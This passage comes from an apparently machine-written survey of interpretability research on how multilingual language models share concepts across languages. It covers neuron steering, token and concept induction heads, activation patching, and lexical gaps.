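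If translations compete, weakening one language should also make it easier to bring in another. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in 21 languages. When they strengthened the neurons for a different language, the model answered in that language 43% of the time. When they also switched off the neurons for the language of the question, this rose to 55%. Doing both also worked better than strengthening alone with two other editing methods. In one successful case, the model was asked "How are you today?" in German and answered in Japanese that it was well.

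### When a translation gets through

Weakening one word form can let a translation through only if the edit leaves the concept intact. Lasnier and colleagues removed 1% of the attention heads in Gemma-3-12B while the model translated from English into French. When they removed the heads that matter most for the output language, the model mixed French with English and other languages. When they removed those that matter most for preserving meaning, it kept writing French but left out part of the content.

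The rival word must also already have a high probability, as English words often do. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how translation develops during training, found that English words for a concept generally have higher log-probabilities than words in other languages, even when English is neither the source nor the target. A word in a language with little training text will seldom be the second most likely. If the leading word is far enough ahead, it stays the most likely even after it is weakened, as the English word usually did when Gonen and colleagues deleted language information from multilingual BERT.

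Finally, the model must still write coherently after the edit. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) cautions that a high share of text in the new language does not prove that the output is coherent. Strong edits that pushed small Qwen and Llama models from English into Chinese often made them repeat themselves in loops, and the final layer was the most fragile.

Fluent text in a new language may not preserve the original content. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B in which researchers replaced the activity of neurons tied to Hindi's own script with activity from English. The measured quality of the output appeared to improve, but only because the model had switched from Hindi to English, which is easier for it to predict. Sometimes it switched to Bengali or another language instead. In one sample, a Hindi text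 about a player with 49 games for a club corresponds to an English text about a "49-year-old Spaniard", which is still about football but is not a translation.

### Other reasons for a change of language

A model might start from English and need a signal to switch to another language. Removing that signal would then bring out English without any competition between translations. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) used the tuned lens to compare outputs in the right and the wrong language. Words of the target language overtook English in the last few layers when the output was in the right language, while English stayed ahead when it was in the wrong one.

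An English default and competition are compatible. In the formula for the logit, a default is an extra amount added to every English word, so it can determine which language wins but not which English word. Gemma-2's answers show both effects. Without the Spanish component, "The" rose to 5% on the request for "red", as a default would predict, but "Red" and "red" together had 42%, which required the concept of red.

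Gurgurov and colleagues gave models 70 English questions and switched off the neurons for widely used languages one after another. When the dominant language was suppressed, the models fell back on the next most probable one. So there seems to be an order of languages behind English, and a model that switches away from a weakened language does not always have to switch to English.

General damage is another possibility. A model that has lost some of its ability may produce whatever is most common in its training text, which for many models is English. Even a targeted edit does some general damage. When *The Interlingua Hypothesis* removed the attention heads most important for translation, scores fell in all eight target languages by roughly twice as much as when it removed random heads, so about half of the loss would have occurred whichever heads were removed.

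A model sometimes switches languages even when nobody has edited it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their method uses two more copies of the model to describe hidden states in sentences. One copy writes the description, and the other learns to rebuild the state from it. A description is good if the state can be rebuilt from it accurately.

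In the Russian case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted references to languages in five conversations, each with a different language. The language of the answer came up well before the answer began, while other foreign languages hardly came up.

A weakened English signal would not explain why one particular language was present so early. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint cues and answer in it. They later found training data of this kind. Anthropic names these data as the cause in its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

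The descriptions are not fully reliable because they often contain invented details about the text. The researchers trust themes more when they recur over many tokens, as the references to Russian did. The altered prompt and the faulty data provide independent support. Retraining the model without those examples would be the most direct test.

Russian words still needed higher logits than English ones to appear in Claude's output. They had higher logits because training had strengthened the Russian words, not because anything had weakened the English ones.

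### Telling the explanations apart

Several checks can separate competition from the other explanations:

| Check | Expected if translations compete | Expected otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Run the unedited model on the same prompts | no switch | the switch occurs anyway, if training caused it |
| Remove random parts of the same size from the same layers | the original word stays first | a similar switch, if damage caused it |
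| Strengthen the part instead of removing it | the original word gains | the output gets worse again, if the edit is merely disruptive |
| Remove the concept and keep the language signal | right language, wrong meaning | the language breaks down too, if the damage is general |
| Keep the rival word out of the prompt | the translation still appears | it disappears, if the model was copying |
| Weaken English as well | a translation in a third language | no translation, if the switch was only a default to English |
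| Compare the scores before the edit | the new word was already a strong rival | the new word had no special lead over unrelated words |

The third check is the one that ruled out most of the recurring features that Nguyen and colleagues had found in Gemma.

It is also worth checking that the edit does not harm other languages or tasks, as *LangFIR* did for languages. A reader also has to compare the output's meaning with the original, because a program that identifies languages would count the "49-year-old Spaniard" as a successful switch to English.

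Neither of the two main experiments passes every check. Deng, Hu and colleagues removed concept and language separately and measured the side effects, but their prompts always contained the English word. Tezuka and Inoue's Japanese and Italian prompts avoid that problem, but their written texts lack a comparison with random neurons. A cleaner test would ask for the Spanish translation of a German word in a prompt without any English, and then weaken both Spanish and English. If the model produced the French word "amour", neither copying from the prompt nor a default to English could explain it.

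## Copying by spelling and copying by meaning: removing one route exposes the other

Without its Spanish component, Gemma-2 answered "Love". It may have been expressing the concept in English or just repeating a word from the prompt. Language models have components for both. Names and phrases recur in most texts, and a model can copy them token by token or through their meaning. The two methods usually produce the same words, so the difference only shows when a researcher disables one of them.

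### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token $B$ followed token $A$ before, and $A$ comes up again, the head makes $B$ more likely:

$$A\;B\;\ldots\;A \;\rightarrow\; B$$

This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one copies information about each token into the next position, so the hidden state at $B$ also records that $A$ came before it. When $A$ recurs, the later one, the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of the token there, $B$. This works for any $A$ and $B$, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested for such heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing a language doesn't help.

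Some heads that passed this test also did more than literal copying. When a 40-layer model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head in layer 7 attended to the earlier word whose translation came next, even where the word order differed. On balance it contributed to the correct translations, but it did not always raise their logits directly. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output first, which would fit if the head copied a meaning that those layers then turned into words.

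Copying one token at a time cannot explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. "Potatoes" can be two tokens in English and four in French.

### Finding heads that copy whole words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models have a second kind of induction head, the *concept head*, which copies the meaning of a whole word, however many tokens it has. The kind described above, which copies the exact next token, is a *token head*.

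To find them, they wrote prompts with a string of random tokens, a word of several tokens, and then the same random string again. One such word is "waxwing", a bird whose name splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After the second random string, the model should write "w". In a corrupted version of the prompt, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so that there was nothing to copy. They then took one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt, inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt, and measured how much more likely "ax" became at the following step:

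$$\text{concept score} = \text{mean}_c\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{output inserted}) - P(c_2)\right]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word. A head that copies only the next token would raise "w" at that position, so a head that raises "ax" probably carries the whole word. The token score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the next token.

They scored every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 1,024 names such as "Paul Chambers". Single heads had very little effect. The best concept head in Llama-2 raised the probability of a name's second token by only 0.0011, which was still about ten times the effect of the next best head. These heads don't simply copy lists of tokens, because no head's effect on the second token of a random string was more than a third of the largest effect on names.

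The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When Llama-2 is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". A model has usually combined a word's fragments into one meaning by the last fragment, so a concept head should attend there. The concept heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. Few heads score high on both measures.

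What a head copies depends on its weights, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these matrices for the 80 best concept heads in Llama-2 and applied the sum to the states of single words. They then tested analogies such as

$$\text{Athens} - \text{Greece} + \text{China} \approx \text{Beijing}$$

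The nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unprocessed states. The token heads' matrices did better on spelling, as in "coding" − "code" + "dance" ≈ "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either set of matrices, but verb forms like "searches" worked only with those of the token heads. The two kinds of head therefore extract different information from the same hidden state.

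### Which tasks fail

Feucht and colleagues then removed the heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring, by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. They tested the model on numbered lists. A prompt might contain ten French words followed by their English translations, with the last translation missing. Other lists asked for synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or exact copies, and each task had 1,024 prompts. In Llama-2, the results were as follows:

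| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Translating into English | holds up | fails |
| Synonyms and antonyms | holds up | fails |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Capitalising English words | holds up | holds up |

Token heads would give the wrong answer in the translation task, which strengthens the translation result. The last item in each list follows the number 10, and in the first list the word after 10 is French. A token head that continues the pattern would copy that French word, so the concept heads must supply the right one.

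Copying English words shows why such experiments need to remove each kind of head separately. The model can still copy "coin" without the token heads or without the concept heads, probably because either route is enough by itself. Someone who removed only one kind would therefore conclude that the model doesn't need it. Removing both kinds together would test this explanation directly, and should make even ordinary words hard to copy.

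The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo-2, removing the concept heads also impaired the copying of random tokens. In Pythia, removing the token heads also impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the other models, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that its two routes are still partly fused. Even in Llama-2, removing the concept heads did less harm to translation when the French words were single tokens, so token heads may help translate those words.

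### When the routes disagree

In copying, both routes give the same word. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied an English task where they can give different words. The model reads about a technician whose pronoun is "he", then about a customer whose pronoun is "she", and must fill in the pronoun in a later sentence about the technician. Repeating the latest pronoun gives "she", while retrieving the technician and his pronoun as a unit gives "he".

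Researchers searched for the heads behind each kind of copying and removed them by setting their outputs to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 29 concept-copying heads lowered accuracy from 88% to 30%. On a second set of prompts, removing one token-copying head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Removing equal numbers of random heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Before the token-copying head was removed, Qwen apparently had the right pronoun available, but the token route outweighed it.

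Removing token-copying heads also raised accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, but it lowered accuracy in the other four models, though only slightly in one. In Llama, removing the concept-copying heads did no more damage than removing random ones. Each test used only 50 examples. Still, the Qwen result is the clearest case of an edit that improves an answer by disabling the stronger route.

The concept route also seems able to develop when the token route is weak. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which removed most of the training signal for copying. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, yet concept heads still formed. The model correctly translated 6.1% of words from eight languages into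 English, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary model. Both figures are low, but there is no sign that translation got worse.

### A copy that turns into a paraphrase

Feucht and colleagues also gave Llama-2 a literary sentence twice and let it write the sentence again. The narrator says he has reread his comments on a poet's lines, "not without pleasure", and has "in many cases" caught himself borrowing light from the poet's "fiery orb". The intact model copied the sentence exactly. Without the 32 highest-scoring token heads out of its 1,024 heads, it wrote "many times" instead of "in many cases", moved the fiery orb earlier in the sentence, and left out the mention of pleasure.

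With the same number of token heads removed, the other models' outputs kept less of the meaning. OLMo-2's narrator reread the poet's lines rather than his own comments. Pythia's narrator found his comments "in general, true", which is not in the original. When Feucht and colleagues removed only 16 heads from Pythia and gave it more of the sentence to start from, it copied almost everything, changing only the position of a phrase.

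Another test used a short piece of Python code with a loop that collected every second item of a list. Llama-3 rewrote the loop as a single line that does the same thing, but none of the other models' versions was equivalent to the original.

Feucht and colleagues compare the edited models to people with deep dyslexia, who understand written words but cannot reliably read them aloud. One patient read "canary" as "parrot", a related but different bird. The edited models likewise preserved meaning only approximately.

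These are individual examples, so they don't show how often a model paraphrases after such an edit. Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because that number changed the wording without ending the copying. The token route was probably still partly working, since Llama-2 reproduced "a kind of opalescent light" word for word. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also found that copying is hard to switch off by removing the most obvious heads. In the models it covers, removing the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from copying. The paraphrases may therefore come from both routes, with the concept route having more influence than usual.

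### Moving a concept without its language

Dumas and colleagues could move a concept without its language only by intervening at the word to be translated. Feucht and colleagues did it at the last position by replacing only part of the hidden state. They ran Llama-2 on a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt, took only the outputs of the best concept heads, and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese translation prompt.

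In an example from their project page, Feucht and colleagues used "niño" (child) as the Spanish word, and the model answered 孩子, the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs had replaced the concept from the Japanese word but had not changed the output language to Italian. The exchange worked best with about 80 heads, which is also the number whose removal best separated translation from the copying of random tokens.

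So largely different heads seem to supply the concept and the output language, although the last state contains both. This supports the conclusion from averaging over languages and identifies components that carry the shared concept. It also shows what the concept heads do more clearly than the removals could. Removing a head might impair translation for many reasons, but it would not make the model produce the word for "child".

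Feucht and colleagues tried to move only the language in the same way, using *function-vector heads*, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that these heads are distinct from induction heads, although the two kinds are correlated. When Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of Llama-2's function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt and inserted them while the model was translating from German into Russian, it gave the word for the same concept in English.

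The evidence for this half is weaker. The same exchange from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one did not change the answer to Italian. Llama-2 falls back on English easily, so a switch to English is weaker evidence than a switch to Italian would have been. The two roles are also not fully separate, because in both Llama models the same head scores highest as a concept head and as a function-vector head.

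### Why a paraphrase and not a translation

Without its token heads, Llama-2 reworded the English sentence in English rather than translating it. A paraphrase and a translation both replace the original words with others of similar meaning, but a translation also changes the language. The same concept heads contribute to both, since removing them made the model worse at producing English synonyms as well as at translating from French.

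The rivalry between logits can explain this if copying counts as a third contribution to a word's score:

$$z_w \approx c_w + l_w + t_w$$

As before, $c_w$ comes from the concept and $l_w$ from the output-language signal. The new term $t_w$ is what the token heads add to the exact word that came next in the earlier text. In the sentence about the poet, all three terms support "cases". Removing the token heads removes $t_w$, and "times" can then compete because it fits the meaning and is also English. The French "fois" also fits the meaning, but it gets little support from $l_w$ because the model has just read the sentence twice in English and the edit doesn't weaken that signal. In the Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the signal favours Chinese, so the inserted concept comes out as a Chinese word.

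The prompt for OLMo-2 repeated a list of words under the heading "English vocab". Without its token heads, the model stopped copying the list and wrote lines such as "English to French" and "German to English", but it gave no French or German equivalents. The heading had probably made a bilingual word list a likely continuation.

To turn a copy into a translation, an edit would therefore have to weaken the English signal as well as the token heads. A similar combined edit could show how Gemma-2 reached the answer "Love". If "Love" still came first after both the Spanish component and the token heads were removed, the model would have reached it through the concept rather than by repeating the token in the prompt.

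## Limits of sharing: how common concepts form in training and where they are missing

Most experiments on shared concepts used common nouns in languages with plenty of training text. With other words and languages, a model may share a concept only partly across languages, or fail to put it into words. Studies of training, wrong answers and awkward words give some idea of how often this happens and why.

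### When the shared concepts appear

A model might first build separate concepts for each language and merge them later. Körner and colleagues could check this because they ran the averaging test throughout EuroLLM's training, which covered about 4 trillion tokens. For the first 90% of training, English made up half of the text, French and Spanish about 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. None of it was Swahili or Welsh.

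For most pairs of languages, the averaged state worked about as well as ordinary translation from early in training. The first saved copy of the model was made after about 48 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the way through. At first, a state from an English prompt was only slightly better at producing an English word than an average that contained no English. The gap should have been much larger if English had started out with its own separate concepts.

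However, the baseline at each point was the same model's ordinary translation, which was poor at first. The early copies mostly repeated the input word even when prompted to translate it. The result therefore shows that the model shared concepts about as soon as it could translate them, not that it had good concepts after 1% of training.

Two larger models gave similar results for translation into English. In Apertus-8B, patching already worked in the first available copy, saved after 210 billion training tokens, and improved little afterwards. The abrupt changes that Bayazit and colleagues' probes detected in Apertus came later, so they probably do not mark when shared concepts formed. The averaged states also worked in OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on an English corpus that accidentally included some other languages. Unlike in Apertus-8B, however, they kept improving throughout training,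 and states from English prompts generally worked better.

### How fully each language joins

In EuroLLM, the averaged state improved most on ordinary translation when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, which is also the order of their shares of the training text. The input language mattered less, as expected, since the edit overwrites the state the model built from the input word. It still mattered somewhat, since accuracy fluctuated much more on prompts with Swahili words than on the others.

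Native speakers sorted the answers that the averaged states produced in English and Chinese, and some of those in Russian. More answers were partly right than completely wrong. Typical partly right answers were "drink" for liquor, "dress" for skirt and "arrow" for archer. So a state can contain roughly the right area of meaning without specifying the exact concept. When the model missed the exact concept, it chose a more general word more often than a more specific one. In Russian, a larger share of the errors were grammatical, such as a wrong ending.

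For the last 10% of training, EuroLLM's developers switched from translated sentences paired mostly with English to ones that connected many languages directly. Ordinary translation improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, and the averaged states produced the exact expected word more often. Körner and colleagues credit the new translations. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same time, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

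Reasoning models show a similar gradient between languages. Liu and colleagues gave school-level maths problems in 11 languages to three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They cut the written reasoning off at various points and made the model answer at once. Their score for unwritten reasoning is

$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

where $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model sees a share $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible text. The largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. The smallest scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. A model that is simply worse at maths in Swahili would also get a lower score, so the gap overstates the difference in unwritten reasoning. Even so, it is hard to square with a model that turns every problem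 into the same internal form and solves it there equally well.

### Models that never saw a second language

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model must learn languages together for them to share concepts. They used Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The main versions have 125 million parameters and were trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. In an audit of the nine languages in the main experiments, the non-English text contained at most 0.1% English.

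The first test measured whether sentences that lie close together in the English model, for example, have German translations that lie close together in the German model. The measure is 1 when two arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. It averaged 0.78 over 36 pairs of languages, compared with 0.17 when sentences were matched at random. English and German reached 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. The similarity grew with the amount of training text. It also appeared in five models with about a billion parameters or more, all from different research groups.

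Two models can have the same arrangement in different coordinates. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a single rotation that turns one model's states into the other's:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert^2$$

Each row of $X$ is one model's state for a sentence, and the same row of $Y$ is the other model's state for its translation. The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all angles and distances unchanged. $W$ was fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs. For new sentences, the state nearest to the rotated one belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

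They then rotated the English model's state at a country's name and patched it into another model's prompt about the capital of a different country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. A state from the receiving model itself did so in 76–98% of cases, and a random state did so in about half.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any rise in probability, so the German model may often have kept its original answer as its first choice. They also chose the patch's starting layer separately for each language, to suit the rotated states. The comparison with random states still shows that the rotated state carried information about the country in a form that a model not trained on English could use.

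A 2026 workshop study of the same family, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, reports that one model's states steer another's predictions in the expected direction even without a rotation, most strongly in early and middle layers. In the larger study, however, unrotated states did worse than chance. The larger study is more convincing here, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, and the 0.2% figure suggests that these models do not.

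Similar concepts can apparently form without any mixed-language text, because texts in different languages describe the same world. Separate training does not give models a common set of coordinates, so Zhou and colleagues needed translated sentences to link them afterwards. A multilingual model has to develop common coordinates during training. Its shared layers may make this possible, which would fit the older finding by Wu, Conneau and colleagues that separate early layers did far more harm than separate vocabularies.

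### Facts that get lost on the way out

A model may share a concept across languages and still be unable to express it in some of them. When Llama-2 is asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers decode to "Ottawa", but it answers 多伦多 ("Toronto").

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Lost in Multilinguality*, using 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They tested Llama-2-7B in 12 of the languages and Bloom-560M in seven, and used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers. In Llama-2, the answer began to rise in rank at layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. At layer 28 of 32, the English answer began to fall in rank while the answer in the question's language kept rising. In Bloom, the corresponding layers were 15 and 19.

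When the model answered a factual question correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, the correct answer still became more likely in the middle layers. Near the final layer, a wrong word in the language of the question became more likely than the correct answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had retrieved the right fact and that the error arose when it switched languages.

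To repair this, they skipped the last two layers of Llama-2 and the last three of Bloom. In their place they put one linear function per language,

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W h_n + b,$$

which they fitted on 25 facts per type of question that the model already answered correctly. They compared the average accuracy with that of other remedies:

| Method | Llama-2 | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
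| Linear function in place of the last layers | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Further training on the same number of facts | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| Translating the word decoded before the last layers | 13.9% | 15.7% |

The facts used for fitting cannot explain the gain, because the model already answered those correctly. A simpler computation recovered answers that the original last layers had lost, so some errors arise in those layers. But replacing them removed only about 16% of Llama-2's errors and 15% of Bloom's. The other errors may come from the layers just before the replaced ones, from a failure to retrieve the fact, or from facts that the model never learned in any language. The evidence does not show that the change of language causes most wrong answers.

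### Questions that go wrong on the way in

Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands a language without requiring it to write in that language, since it only has to answer with a letter. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether a model is more likely to fail when its hidden states for a question differ from those for the English version.

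Their index compares the states for a text followed by each possible answer. Let $e_i$ be the English state with option $i$ and $f_i$ the state for its translation. A question counts as aligned if

$$\cos(e_i, f_i) > \cos(e_i, f_j) \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

One index requires, for example, that "I am a cat. Meow!" be closer to "Je suis un chat. Miaou!" than to the French version in which the cat barks. A stricter index also requires translations to be more similar to each other than different answers in the same language are. A third compares the texts without the options.

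In Llama-3.1-8B, questions the model got right in both languages were more often aligned than those it got right only in English. This was true in 30 of 33 comparisons across seven languages, three tests and the three indices. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant, so the link is consistent but fairly weak.

Patching had a much larger effect. On a reading test, the model answered 148 questions correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. For these questions, Ravisankar and colleagues copied the English state at the second-to-last position into the Italian run. At layer 14, this corrected 68.9% of the answers. As a control, they copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct answer letter, which corrected 27.7%. The 41.2-point difference must come from the content of the question.

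They take this as evidence that misalignment with English causes the errors. The control rules out that the patch merely supplied the letter, but the English state may already have contained the solution, such as which of the four statements is true. The patch would then have given the Italian run an answer rather than a better understanding of the text. Either way, the later layers could use the English state in an Italian prompt. For these questions, the problem must therefore arise by the middle layers, well before the point where Llama-2 lost "Ottawa".

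### Larger models rely less on English

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, propose a third reason for failure, which is that a model may process a question in the region of its own language and never make full use of the shared one. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions, with one test in 122 languages, one in 15 and one in 10. At every fourth layer, they applied the logit lens to the full text of the answers and computed

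$$\log \frac{p(\text{answers in the question's language})}{p(\text{answers in English})}.$$

In the small models, this ratio was negative in the middle layers, meaning English had more probability than the question's own language. In the larger models, the question's language had more over much of the network, for instance from layer 22 on in Gemma 2 27B.

Languages with a higher ratio tended to have lower accuracy and less consistent answers, but the strength of this relation varied a lot. For consistency on the 122-language test, the correlation was −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model, −0.2 in the middle one and zero in the largest. On a common-sense test in 10 languages, it was about −0.9 at every size.

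Lim and colleagues then steered the models towards English by adding the average difference between the English and other-language states for 50 questions. This made the small models more accurate, especially in languages with low scores and Latin script, while steering the other way made them less accurate. Larger models gained less. On two of the tests, the largest Qwen model seemed to become more consistent with its English answers but less accurate.

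The steering results support the view that small models often have better information in a form close to English, but they don't show that every model should use such a form. The ratio measures closeness to English words, so it would not detect a shared concept that was no closer to English than to Hindi. The larger models also answered more questions correctly while relying less on English. They may have learned more facts separately in each language, as Lim and colleagues suggest, or their shared concepts may be less close to English.

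### One word for several concepts

Languages also divide up meanings differently. Swahili, for instance, has one word for both belly and womb. In *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023) compared these divisions in a text available in all those languages and found that concrete concepts are more likely to match one word in each language. That would help explain why nouns that can be pictured easily are a simple case for shared concepts.

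The Spanish "mañana" can mean morning or tomorrow. EuroLLM normally translated it as "morning", but with a state averaged over other languages it translated it as "tomorrow". As with "avocat", averaging removed the ambiguity, and Körner and colleagues think it favours the sense shared by the other languages' words.

Some of the model's apparent errors have the same cause. The reference answer for the French "femme" was "wife", but "woman" is just as good. The model translated "pécheur" (sinner) as "fisherman", which is the meaning of "pêcheur", a word that differs only in its accent.

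These cases show that the shared representation can keep two senses apart even when a language has one word for both. They don't show whether the state for "mañana" holds both senses or only the more common one before the model selects a sense. A fairly simple test would be to insert that same state into prompts for several languages and check whether the words for morning and tomorrow both become more probable.

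### Same spelling, different meaning

Words that two languages spell alike but use differently are harder for a model to translate, because copying the spelling produces a real word with the wrong meaning. The French "coin" means corner, but EuroLLM translated it into English as "coin". It also left "course" unchanged where the test expected "racing". As with "tour", using the averaged state made such copying less common, because the average came from languages that spell the word differently.

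*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five open models on words spelled the same in English and in Spanish, French or German. Some of the models did well when the words also shared a meaning, but they often scored below random guessing when the meanings differed, as with "gift", which means poison in German. A lack of knowledge alone would produce scores at about the level of guessing, so the shared spelling must have pushed the models toward wrong answers.

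Neither study looked for the cause inside the model. The token heads that copy spelling in Llama-2 are an obvious candidate, and removing them while the model translates "coin" might allow it to output "corner".

### Words without an equivalent

Averaging a concept over several languages requires a word for it in each one, so the method fails for the German "Waldeinsamkeit" if the other languages have no equivalent. Dumas and colleagues excluded such words from their experiments. Their test with written definitions would be easier to adapt, because a language can describe a feeling that it has no single word for. If a model builds the meaning of "Waldeinsamkeit" from shared parts, inserting its internal state for the word into an English prompt should produce a definition that mentions both the forest and solitude. A definition that mentions only loneliness would miss part of the meaning,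 as "drink" does for liquor.

Some evidence comes from measurements of similarity. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied emotion words in models trained only on Korean and English. They used 19 Korean words with no single-word English equivalent and 27 English words with no single-word Korean equivalent. They put each word into the sentence "I am ..." or its Korean counterpart, took the model's vector for the word, and measured how close the nearest word in the other language was.

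Words with no equivalent in the other language generally had more distant neighbours than words that had one. This held in 94% of the 4,000 variants of the measurement that started from Korean and 97% of those that started from English. A classifier that combined several variants identified 18 of the 19 Korean words without an equivalent and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also flagged a fair number of ordinary words.

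The models therefore do not simply merge such a word with its closest translation. But Jung and colleagues took most of their vectors from the first and last layers, where a word's language has the most influence, and did not measure the middle layers. They also changed nothing inside the models, so the distances do not show whether a model can use these concepts in the other language.

The classifier missed only one Korean word, 기고만장하다, which can mean to be enraged or to be in one's glory. Only one of these senses lacks an English word, and the single short sentence given to the model did not show which sense was meant.
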